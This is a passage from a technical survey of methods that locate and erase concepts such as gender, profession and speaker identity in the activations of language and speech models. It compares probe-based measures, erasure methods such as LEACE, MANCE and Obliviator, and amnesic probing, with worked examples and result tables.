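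In Gemma-2-2B, some of NDM's subspaces also had a strong effect in one test and almost none in the other. The baseline methods' subspaces that had a strong effect in one test usually had a strong effect in the other too. This difference is good evidence that NDM separates the two mechanisms better than the baselines do, although Huang and Hahn advise caution because nobody has worked out the mechanisms in detail.

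The main limitation of NDM for finding a particular concept is that its subspaces may be too large. In the language models, it started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, and merging makes them larger. Huang and Hahn expect variables with few values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller subspaces. NDM's subspace would then contain other information along with the concept, and a supervised method would have to find the concept's direction within it. Some of the smaller subspaces also had no clear interpretation.

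The method also assumes that meaningful subspaces are at right angles to each other. This assumption may be wrong, and it makes the result depend on how each coordinate is scaled, as it does for PCA and mean projection.

### A separate subspace for each region

NDM uses the same subspaces for every activation. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into regions and give each region a subspace of its own. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model in which an activation from region $k$ has the form

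$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ span its local subspace, $z$ is a position within that subspace, and $\epsilon$ is noise, independent in each coordinate. Training adjusts the centres, subspaces, noise level and relative frequencies of the regions to maximise the probability of the observed activations. The trained model can then calculate the probability that a new activation came from each region.

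The two-coordinate example fits this form exactly. It has two regions, centred on the class means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and one local direction, the diagonal $(1,1)$. The remaining noise has a variance of 0.2 in each coordinate. Given enough data, MFA would find the class means without labels, and subtracting one from the other would give the mean difference. But MFA finds whatever clusters describe the data best, and in real activations these may be unrelated to the concept of interest.

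Shafran and colleagues trained models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with ten local dimensions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions distinguished sports leagues from government committees. Others covered broad topics such as film genres. Concepts often spanned several regions, as they span several latents in an autoencoder. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighbourhood for emotions. In the 8,000-region models, 61% of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

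They tested whether changing the parts that represent a variable changes the model's output accordingly. The variables were the continent, language and country associated with a named entity, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The last column of the table gives the results of DAS, a supervised method that trains a subspace by swapping its contents between inputs:

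| | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
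| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

MFA outperformed the autoencoders on every task and came close to DAS on several, but was far behind DAS on answer position. It was not fully unsupervised here, because a procedure trained on the task selected which centres and local directions to use, as it did for the autoencoders. Shafran and colleagues also trained MFA on the benchmark's data, which may have given it an advantage over autoencoders trained on general text.

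The centres alone worked almost as well as the full model for the three attributes in Gemma-2-2B. For answer position, using only the centres reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%. The attributes therefore depend mainly on which region an activation is in, while answer position depends on where it lies within that region.

To steer a model, Shafran and colleagues moved activations partway towards a region's centre instead of adding a fixed direction. On AxBench's ratings for concept and fluency, this roughly doubled the median score on Gemma-2-2B and raised it by about a third on Llama-3.1-8B, although one of the Llama layers did less well. The method outperformed autoencoders and mean differences in most settings, but not prompting or ReFT-r1. As with the latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected, the concepts were ones that the method had already found, so the test doesn't measure how often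 MFA has a region for a concept that someone chooses in advance.

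## Measuring what lies inside and outside the subspace

Linear probes can test a subspace found by any of these methods. We split each activation into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, then train a probe on each part. Naowarat and colleagues do this for two concepts, one that the subspace should represent and one that it should not, which gives four measures.

### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

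Retention and leakage are the accuracies of probes that predict the subspace's own concept. Purity and interference are the error rates of probes that predict the second concept. High purity means a probe inside the subspace often gets the second concept wrong, and low interference means a probe outside it still gets the second concept right.

| | Predicts | From the part | Best value | Worst value |
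|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | the concept | inside | accuracy on whole activations | accuracy of the majority guess |
| Leakage | the concept | outside | accuracy of the majority guess | accuracy on whole activations |
| Purity | the second concept | inside | error of the majority guess | error on whole activations |
| Interference | the second concept | outside | error on whole activations | error of the majority guess |

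For example, probes on whole BERT activations for the biographies predict gender with 99.1% accuracy and profession with 74.7%. Always guessing the most common class is right 53.5% of the time for gender and 30.0% for profession. The retention of a gender subspace can therefore range from 53.5% to 99.1%, and its purity from 25.3% to 70.0%. These limits are approximate, because a probe trained on fewer coordinates overfits less and can slightly outperform one trained on the whole activation.

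In the two-coordinate example, the best possible retention is 95.2% and the best possible leakage is 50%:

| | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier direction | 95.2% | 68% |
| Mean difference | 84.1% | 50% |
| LEACE | 95.2% | 50% |

LEACE reaches both limits because the part its oblique projection removes, $(x_1 - 0.8\,x_2,\ 0)$, contains the best classifier's score, and the remainder contains no information about the class. An orthogonal projection must use the same direction for both parts, so it can reach only one of the limits here.

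### Why the test needs three sets of data

Naowarat and colleagues estimate the subspace on one set of data, train the probes on a second and score them on a third. They score the probes on new data because a probe can memorise its training examples. They estimate the subspace on separate data because LEACE is guaranteed a perfect leakage score on the data it was fitted to, regardless of how well it works on other data.

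He and his colleagues measured the difference this makes on their 85 pairs of facial attributes, using activations from four image models. After LEACE, a linear probe trained and scored on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair and every model. On new photographs, each model's average AUROC was between 0.538 and 0.554. They kept all photographs of each person on the same side of each split, since a probe might otherwise score well by recognising people from the fitting data.

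With three sets, we can also find out why leakage is high. If leakage falls to chance when we refit the subspace on the probes' training data, the original subspace did not generalise to new data.

### Several subspaces can predict the same concept

For the biographies, Naowarat and colleagues compared several estimators, including the weights of a logistic classifier and LEACE. They also tested random subspaces. All the figures are percentages:

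| | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender subspace** | | | | |
| Best value | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Classifier weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| **Profession subspace** | | | | |
| Best value | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| Classifier weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
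| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

The classifier's gender direction and LEACE's have the same retention, but removing the classifier's direction lowers the accuracy of a new probe only from 99.1% to 98.7%. The first round of INLP also had almost no effect. LEACE lowers the accuracy to 58.6%, which is close to the majority rate but doesn't equal it because the probes were tested on new data.

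Even a random subspace can have high retention. When Naowarat and colleagues switched to a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, accuracy on profession was 84.1% using only a random subspace, the same as with the whole activation. Leakage was 84.2%, so removing that subspace did not reduce accuracy.

If many subspaces have high retention, a finding about one of them may not hold for the others. This matters for claims about the geometry of concepts, such as how many dimensions a concept has or whether two concepts are at right angles. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), for example, estimated grammatical subspaces from probes and argued that they form a hierarchy.

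Suppose the first two of three coordinates both equal the gender label, and the direction for a second concept is $(0,1,1)$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has the gender direction $(1,0,0)$, at right angles to the second concept's direction, while a probe that uses only the second coordinate has $(0,1,0)$, at 45 degrees to it. Both probes always predict the label correctly, so retention gives no reason to prefer either angle.

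Both directions fail the leakage test, since removing either one leaves the other copy of the label. Only removing $(1,1,0)$, the mean difference, eliminates both copies. Low leakage therefore narrows down the subspace much more than high retention does. Naowarat and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions about geometry only from subspaces with high retention and low leakage.

### Why gender and profession give different answers

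LEACE's gender subspace is almost perfectly separated from profession. A probe restricted to this subspace predicts profession no better than always choosing the most common one, and removing the subspace raises the error on profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. The profession subspace is much less separated from gender. A probe restricted to it predicts gender with 73.4% accuracy, and removing it raises the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

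The number of dimensions explains much of this asymmetry. Gender has two values and a one-dimensional subspace, while profession has 28 values and needs many more directions. If the gender direction lay inside the profession subspace, removing the profession subspace would remove gender too, but removing the gender direction would remove only one of the many directions that distinguish professions. A single direction also can't predict 28 professions well, so a gender subspace will almost always have high purity. Even the random direction in the table has the best possible purity and interference.

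The profession subspace from the classifier weights has low purity but almost no interference. A probe restricted to this subspace predicts gender with 86.5% accuracy, yet removing the subspace doesn't make gender harder to predict, so BERT must also represent gender elsewhere. Low purity doesn't imply high interference when the activations contain the same information more than once.

Correlations in the data also affect the scores. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for women and 0 for men, and 15% of surgeons and 90% of nurses are women. The coordinate then averages 0.15 among surgeons and 0.9 among nurses, so LEACE has to include it in the profession subspace. Some of the overlap between the two subspaces may therefore reflect who works in which profession more than how BERT arranges the concepts.

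Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, show that a correlation in the text can make even the right subspace appear to leak a lot of information. In their example, one coordinate represents whether a verb is singular or plural, and the other represents which verb it is. The text contains only "goes", 70% of the time, and "walk", 30% of the time. Removing the first coordinate should remove grammatical number, but anyone who knows the verb still knows its number. The remaining coordinate therefore contains 0.88 bits of information about number, which is all the information about number in this text. Reducing this to zero would mean erasing the verb as well.

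They break the correlation by combining the inside part of one activation with the outside part of another, chosen independently. They then use the language model's predictions for the next word to calculate how much each part determines the word's grammatical number. The right subspace now gets the best score. However, many of the combined activations would never occur in the model, so the result partly depends on how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

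The four criteria of Guerner and colleagues (2023) closely match those of Naowarat and colleagues, but the two papers use "containment" differently. Guerner and colleagues use it to mean that the subspace holds nothing besides the concept, which is similar to purity, while Naowarat and colleagues use it for the combination of high retention and low leakage.

Another option is to measure leakage separately for each value of the second concept. Pont and Garth trained separate gender probes within each task class of the biographies. Most of the erasure methods they tested met the linear criterion on the dataset as a whole but still had high leakage within the classes.

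### Speech sounds and speakers in HuBERT

Naowarat and colleagues also tested HuBERT, a speech model trained on audio without labels. The concepts were the speaker and the phone, meaning the speech sound at a given moment, with 39 classes. They used layer 11, which earlier work had found best for phonetic tasks. They estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 people. They then used speech from another 40 people for the probes, with 240 minutes for training and 100 minutes for testing. The phones were the same in all three sets, but no speech from the test speakers was used to estimate the subspaces.

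Besides classifier weights, LEACE and SAL (the method that removes the covariance with the labels by orthogonal projection), the comparison included two estimators that use class means in different ways. Linear discriminant analysis looks for directions $u$ along which the class means are far apart relative to the spread within each class. If $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the class means and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance within classes, it maximises

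$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma_b\, u}{u^\top \Sigma_w\, u}$$

With two classes, the solution is the classifier direction from the two-coordinate example. Centroid principal component analysis (PCA) applies PCA to the classes' average activations. It maximises only the numerator, so in that example it returns the mean difference. Keeping every direction in which the averages differ gives the same subspace as SAL.

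| | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phone subspace** | | | | |
| Best value | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
| Classifier weights | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 22.0 |
| Centroid PCA | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.6 | 21.1 |
| SAL | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |
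| **Speaker subspace** | | | | |
| Best value | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |
| Classifier weights | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
| Centroid PCA | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| SAL | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |

LEACE almost exactly matches linear discriminant analysis on retention and purity, and SAL on leakage and interference, as in the two-coordinate example. This makes LEACE the best estimator overall, though classifier weights retain slightly more information about phones.

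The estimators differ most in how much other information their speaker subspaces contain. A probe restricted to SAL's subspace predicts the phone with about 61% accuracy, compared with 12% for LEACE's. Much of the variation in one person's speech comes from the changing phones. An orthogonal projection onto the directions in which speakers differ keeps any of this variation that lies along those directions, whereas linear discriminant analysis and LEACE use scores in which it largely cancels out.

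Earlier studies used centroid PCA to show that phone and speaker subspaces are nearly at right angles in HuBERT and similar models. The low interference is consistent with this but is weak evidence, because removing a random subspace of the same size does just as little harm to phone information. LEACE's high purity is stronger evidence, because a random subspace contains far more phone information than LEACE's does.

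None of the estimators found a subspace that contains most of the speaker information. The best retention was 48.9% out of a possible 79.9%, and the speaker could still be identified in more than half of the test examples after the subspace was removed. Naowarat and colleagues found the same problem in every layer of HuBERT when they used LEACE. Earlier layers had higher retention but also higher leakage.

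### When the fitted subspace meets new speakers

LEACE guarantees equal means only for the classes in its fitting data. The averages of 40 speakers differ in at most 39 directions, and the averages of 40 other speakers can differ in other directions. More audio from the same speakers would reduce the ordinary estimation error that He and colleagues describe, but it would not solve this problem. Leakage for phones is probably high for a related reason, since new speakers pronounce the same phones differently.

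To test this explanation, Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE on the probes' own training data, which came from the same speakers as the test. Leakage fell to 2.7%, the best possible value, and they describe the other measures as near-optimal too. They then fitted it on a much larger set of recordings, from 1,172 speakers. With so many speakers, the averages can differ in all 768 dimensions of the activations, so the researchers could choose how many to include:

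| Speakers | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

With 40 dimensions, using almost thirty times as many speakers reduced leakage by less than 15 points. Adding dimensions reduced leakage more, but as the subspace grew, it contained more information about phones. At 700 dimensions, leakage was close to its best value, but a probe outside the subspace predicted phones with only 63.4% accuracy, down from 87.8%. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that removing all linear information about speakers inevitably harms phone recognition.

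The fall in purity is hard to interpret, because even 40 random directions predict phones with about 58% accuracy, and any subspace with several hundred directions is likely to predict them well. Interference is more informative, because after 500 dimensions are removed, the other 268 still predict phones with 82.9% accuracy but speakers with only 6.9%. HuBERT therefore has a large subspace that represents phones well and contains little linear information about who is speaking, even though the speaker information does not fit into a small subspace.

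The same difficulty applies to any concept with an open-ended list of values. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, give the example of animals, since nobody is likely to collect activations for every species. They argue that a good method should find a subspace that also contains the animals missing from the fitting data, and they test this without probes. They sample random points from the subspace, move a language model's activations towards each point, and read the text the model produces. If the subspace is exclusive, all the texts should be about animals, and if it is complete, they should cover many kinds of animal.

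Appapogu and colleagues tested ten methods on six concepts and found that affine subspaces, which need not pass through the origin, steered the models more reliably and covered more of the concept than single directions or ordinary linear subspaces. Much of the advantage came from the offset, which they set to the concept's average activation, rather than from the directions. However, sampling from inside a subspace can't reveal a second copy of the concept outside it, so this kind of completeness doesn't replace measuring leakage.

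### Reading the four numbers together

The four measures can be misleading in isolation, so it helps to read them in a fixed order. The row for LEACE's gender subspace in the fine-tuned BERT is a useful example, because three of its four values look perfect:

| | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value | 96.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 15.9 |
| Worst value | 53.5 | 96.1 | 15.9 | 70.0 |
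| LEACE | 95.9 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 15.9 |
| Random | 55.3 | 96.1 | 62.3 | 15.9 |

1. Check that the whole activation predicts the concept well. Here it does, with 96.1% accuracy against 53.5% for guessing. If the two were close, leakage would be low for any subspace and would tell us nothing.
2. Read retention and leakage as shares of the possible range. LEACE retains $(95.9-53.5)/(96.1-53.5)$, or over 99% of what a probe can gain over guessing. By the same calculation, a probe outside the subspace still gets $(68.5-53.5)/(96.1-53.5)$, or about 35% of that gain. The direction predicts gender as well as the whole activation does, but it is not the only place where gender is linearly available.
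3. If leakage is high, refit the subspace on the probes' training data. If it then falls to the majority rate, the estimate did not generalise, and more or different data may help.
4. Compare purity and interference with those of a random subspace of the same size. A random direction has the same interference as LEACE and only slightly lower purity, so these two values are poor evidence that BERT separates gender from profession.
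5. Exchange the two concepts. Removing LEACE's profession subspace from the same model raises the error on gender from 3.9% to 13.8%, while removing a random one raises it only to 4.1%. The overlap between the concepts is visible only from this side.

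## What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

LEACE makes the class means equal, so linear probes can't predict the concept, but nonlinear ones still can. The same is true of INLP. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to three concepts in 13 language models. A newly trained network then predicted the concept 18.6 percentage points more accurately, on average, than always guessing the majority class.

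### Two rings with the same mean

Suppose two classes are equally frequent and each activation has two coordinates. The inner class is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and the outer class around a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. Both class means are $(0,0)$, so the activations linearly guard the concept in the 2023 sense, and LEACE would leave every activation unchanged. But $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is 1 for the inner class and 9 for the outer class, so a nonlinear classifier can use this sum to identify every activation's class correctly.

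No straight boundary comes close to that. The best one lies just outside the inner circle, where it cuts off 39% of the outer class and gives 70% accuracy. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy would not even find this boundary, because the class means are equal.

Removing one direction doesn't erase the concept either. Without the first coordinate, a classifier can still reach 89% accuracy by checking whether $x_2$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which is true of all of the inner class but only 22% of the outer class. A projection must remove both coordinates to reduce accuracy to 50%. Dividing each activation by its length also erases the concept, but it preserves the angle.

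### A second classifier on top of the first

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) studies whether an erased concept can be recovered from the predictions of a classifier trained for another task. A log-linear classifier computes a linear score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does. Activations are log-linearly guarded if no such classifier can predict the concept from them. Someone who trains a log-linear profession classifier on activations guarded for gender might expect its predictions to reveal nothing about gender.

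With two professions, this expectation is correct under certain assumptions. The profession classifier divides the space with one straight boundary, so guessing gender from its prediction amounts to using a linear gender classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues show that with more professions, the predictions can sometimes reveal gender, because several straight boundaries can enclose a region.

The rings are such a case. Suppose a classifier gives five professions the scores $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$, $-x_2$ and $1.5$, and predicts the one with the highest score. For the inner class, none of the first four scores exceeds 1, so it always predicts the fifth profession. For the outer class, the largest of the four is at least $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$, so it never predicts the fifth. A second classifier that receives only the predicted profession can therefore identify the class every time. All the scores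 are linear, but choosing the highest is nonlinear. The biography classifiers choose among 28 professions, so guarding their input doesn't guarantee that their predictions are free of gender information.

### Erasing under one kernel

One way to protect against nonlinear classifiers is to compute nonlinear features of the activations and erase the concept linearly from those features. A kernel is a function that gives the dot product of two feature vectors without listing their features, so the vectors can have infinitely many. In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used kernels to extend the minimax game behind R-LACE. Their method hid gender from some nonlinear classifiers, but they found no single kernel whose features contained all the information about gender. After they erased gender under one kernel, classifiers that used a different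 kernel could therefore still recover it.

The rings show how this can happen. Take the features $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$, whose class means are $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(4.5, 4.5, 0)$. Removing the mean difference leaves $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$, which average zero in both classes. But

$$(x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2 + 4(x_1x_2)^2 = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2$$

This value is 1 for the inner class and 81 for the outer class, so a classifier that squares the remaining features recovers the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) makes the general point that kernel erasure protects only against classifiers that are linear in the same features.

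### Matching whole distributions

To stop every classifier, the edited activations must have the same distribution in each class. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure how far they are from this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the class means in a kernel's feature space. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from one class and $y$ and $y'$ from the other,

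$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y), \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

With this Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. For example, if one class always has the value 0 and the other is equally often 1 and $-1$, the means are equal, but for $\sigma = 1$ the squared MMD is $1 + 0.568 - 1.213 = 0.355$. Kernel erasure computes the features first and then edits them, whereas here the kernel measures what is left after the edit.

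Their method, LEOPARD, trains an orthogonal projection of a chosen rank to minimise the MMD between classes. It works better if LEACE removes the mean difference first, because the training struggles with strong linear signals. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared it with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a nonlinear network to do the erasing. These are the results for BERT activations on the biographies, with standard small neural networks as the classifiers:

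| | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Guessing | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD preserved 14 points more profession accuracy than KRaM at about the same gender accuracy. But on tweets, it did worse than both earlier methods. With 15 dimensions left, its race accuracy was 57.2% and its sentiment accuracy 70.2%, compared with 53.7% and 73.9% for FaRM and KRaM. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear projections, which have to remove many dimensions when the network represents a concept nonlinearly.

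### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

These gender accuracies depend on how good the attacking classifiers are. Akbari and colleagues trained networks three times and support vector machines with seven settings, then reported the highest accuracy of the ten. In one of their experiments, the networks were at chance while a support vector machine was about 80% accurate. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so they had failed to learn information that was already there. With the best earlier method on each dataset, the highest accuracy among these classifiers was still 8 to 14 points above chance.

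Their own method, Obliviator, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures the covariance between kernel features of two variables. If one variable is a two-valued label, HSIC is proportional to the squared MMD between the classes. Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network to edit the activations so that their HSIC with the concept falls while their HSIC with the original activations stays high. If task labels are available, the training also keeps the HSIC with those high.
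2. Find nonlinear functions of the edited activations that covary with the original activations and the task labels but not with the concept. The outputs of these functions are the activations for the next round.

Because the erasure is gradual, Akbari and colleagues could measure how much useful information remained at each stage. They used the set-up of the INLP experiment on tweets and erased race without using the sentiment labels. The table gives sentiment accuracy for each share of happy tweets in African American English:

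| | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Race accuracy down to 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| Race accuracy down to 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Race accuracy down to 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasure reduced performance by less than one point when race and sentiment were uncorrelated and by almost 15 points when the correlation was strongest. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which biases the HSIC estimate.

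The correlation may explain much of it. Suppose race and sentiment agree for 80% of tweets, and a classifier detects sentiment with the same accuracy $a$ for both races. Guessing race from its output is then right $0.8a + 0.2(1-a)$ of the time. Keeping this at or below 55% limits $a$ to about 58%, close to the last value in the table. If the test tweets had the same correlation, no method could have done much better without making more errors for one race than for the other.

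### Keeping the edit close to real activations

Avitan and colleagues argue that an edit damages other information when it moves activations away from the region where activations from natural inputs lie. Their method, MANCE, trains a network to predict the concept and calculates the gradient for each activation, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. It then finds the activation's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations, applies principal component analysis to them, and keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along their main components. It moves the activation along this direction by at most a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. MANCE repeats this many times and retrains the network every eight rounds. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that removes the two directions along which the classes' covariances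 differ most.

The gender erasure tests on the biographies used middle-layer activations from 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. When profession accuracy could fall by at most 5 points, MANCE++ brought gender accuracy to within half a point of chance in 12 models. With a limit of 1 point, it did so in three. Obliviator did not reach that level in any model under either limit.

Restricting the steps to the neighbours' directions seems to matter. Across the three concepts, a version with neither this restriction nor the individual limits on step size left the concept recoverable at 6 to 10 points above chance, compared with at most 1.6 points for MANCE++.

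These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the best round for each model from its scores on the test examples, and they used only a two-layer network as the attacker. The Obliviator experiment showed that networks can miss information that a support vector machine finds. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed test, not as guarantees.

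### A decoder that receives the concept

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder $d$ rebuilds $x$ from $z$ and the concept label $c$. Training minimises

$$\|x - d(z,c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,c)$$

averaged over the data. Since the decoder receives the label, the code doesn't need to contain it, but leaving out anything else makes the reconstruction worse. In the ring example, the code could be the angle. The label supplies the radius, so the reconstruction is perfect although the code reveals nothing about the class.

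They prove that a solution like this preserves as much information as possible. If $z$ is a function of $x$ and independent of $c$, the information it contains about $x$ is

$$I(x;z) = H(x \mid c) - H(x \mid z,c)$$

where $H(x \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about $x$ that remains once $c$ is known. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so no other code that is independent of the concept can contain more.

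The theorem assumes that the code is independent of the concept and does not show that training will make it so. It also assumes that the rest of the information in the activation is unrelated to the concept, which is not true of gender and profession. Simai and colleagues examined this second assumption in a simulation where the concept depended increasingly on one of three hidden variables. Prediction of the concept from the code stayed at chance, but the code lost more information about that variable as the dependence grew.

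On the biographies, they tested the autoencoder and Obliviator with the same attackers, networks with five hidden layers, and reported the best of five training runs for each method. The table gives approximate profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy. The range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without profession labels, which the autoencoder doesn't use:

| | Gender accuracy | Autoencoder | Obliviator |
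|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder was better for all four models, but on Llama, gender could still be predicted well above chance. Simai and colleagues also report a better trade-off on BERT than any of their baselines, which included LEOPARD but not MANCE. Avitan and colleagues used different layers, a smaller sample and a smaller attacking network, so we can't tell from the published numbers which of the two methods is better.

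### Can any method stop every nonlinear classifier?

When Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE in 2023, they conjectured that no general method can defeat every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations. They reasoned that a network might encode information the way cryptography does, making it easy to read with the right key and very hard to find without it.

Suppose that 20 of an activation's 768 coordinates are each 1 or $-1$ at random, and that the concept is the sign of their product. All 20 together determine the concept, but any 19 of them give no information about it. Someone who knew which coordinates to multiply could read the concept perfectly, or erase it by removing one of them. Finding those coordinates from examples with some wrong labels is much harder, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on problems of this kind.

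MMD and HSIC would not help in practice. Obliviator and the autoencoder set their kernel widths to roughly the typical distance between points. With a Gaussian kernel of that width, the squared MMD between the classes would be about $10^{-32}$, even if we knew the 20 coordinates and used only those. This is far too small to estimate from data. To be safe, an erasure method that couldn't find the coordinates would have to destroy much more of the activation.

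There is no evidence that language models represent gender like this. The newer results suggest they don't, since ordinary networks can both find gender in the activations and guide its removal with moderate drawbacks. But the conjecture covers all classifiers and all ways of encoding a concept, so success against a few attackers on a few datasets can't refute it. The autoencoder theorem can't refute it either, because it describes an ideal solution and gives no procedure guaranteed to find one.

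An attacker may also know how the edit works and try to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested this on activations from Qwen2.5-7B. New probes could predict prompt toxicity from the unedited activations with 86.8% accuracy. An edit that matches the means and covariances of the two classes lowered this to 71.3%, but reversing the edit raised it to 84.9%, so the edit had hidden most of the information without removing it. The researchers could not reverse the autoencoder's edit this way, because it compresses each activation to 512 numbers, and accuracy stayed at 77.1%. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but the topic of the prompt alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy.

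### What this means for locating the concept

If only a nonlinear map can erase a concept without losing much else, then no linear subspace contains the whole concept and little else. In the ring example, the only subspace containing all the information about the class is the entire plane, which also contains the angle. The BERT results are less extreme, because a linear projection did bring gender accuracy close to chance. But Saillenfest and Lemberger had to remove 618 of the 768 dimensions to bring it down to 55.9%, and profession accuracy fell by 14.5 points. A better projection might remove fewer dimensions, so 618 is not an estimate of how many gender occupies.

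The single gender direction that LEACE finds in the same kind of activations is therefore where the linearly available gender information lies, and a claim about where BERT represents gender should include that qualification.

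## Removing the subspace and observing the model

Probes can find a concept in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. To test whether it does, researchers erase the concept while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed this test for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which gave the test its name.

### The basic comparison

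The test compares three runs of the same model on the same inputs:

1. Leave the model untouched.
2. Erase the concept subspace from the activations at a chosen layer and let the remaining layers process the result.
3. Do the same with a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions.

If the model performs worse in the second run than in the first, the subspace contained something the model uses. But removing anything from the activations can do damage, and the third run estimates how much damage to expect just from removing that many dimensions. The difference between the second and third runs is therefore the evidence about the concept.

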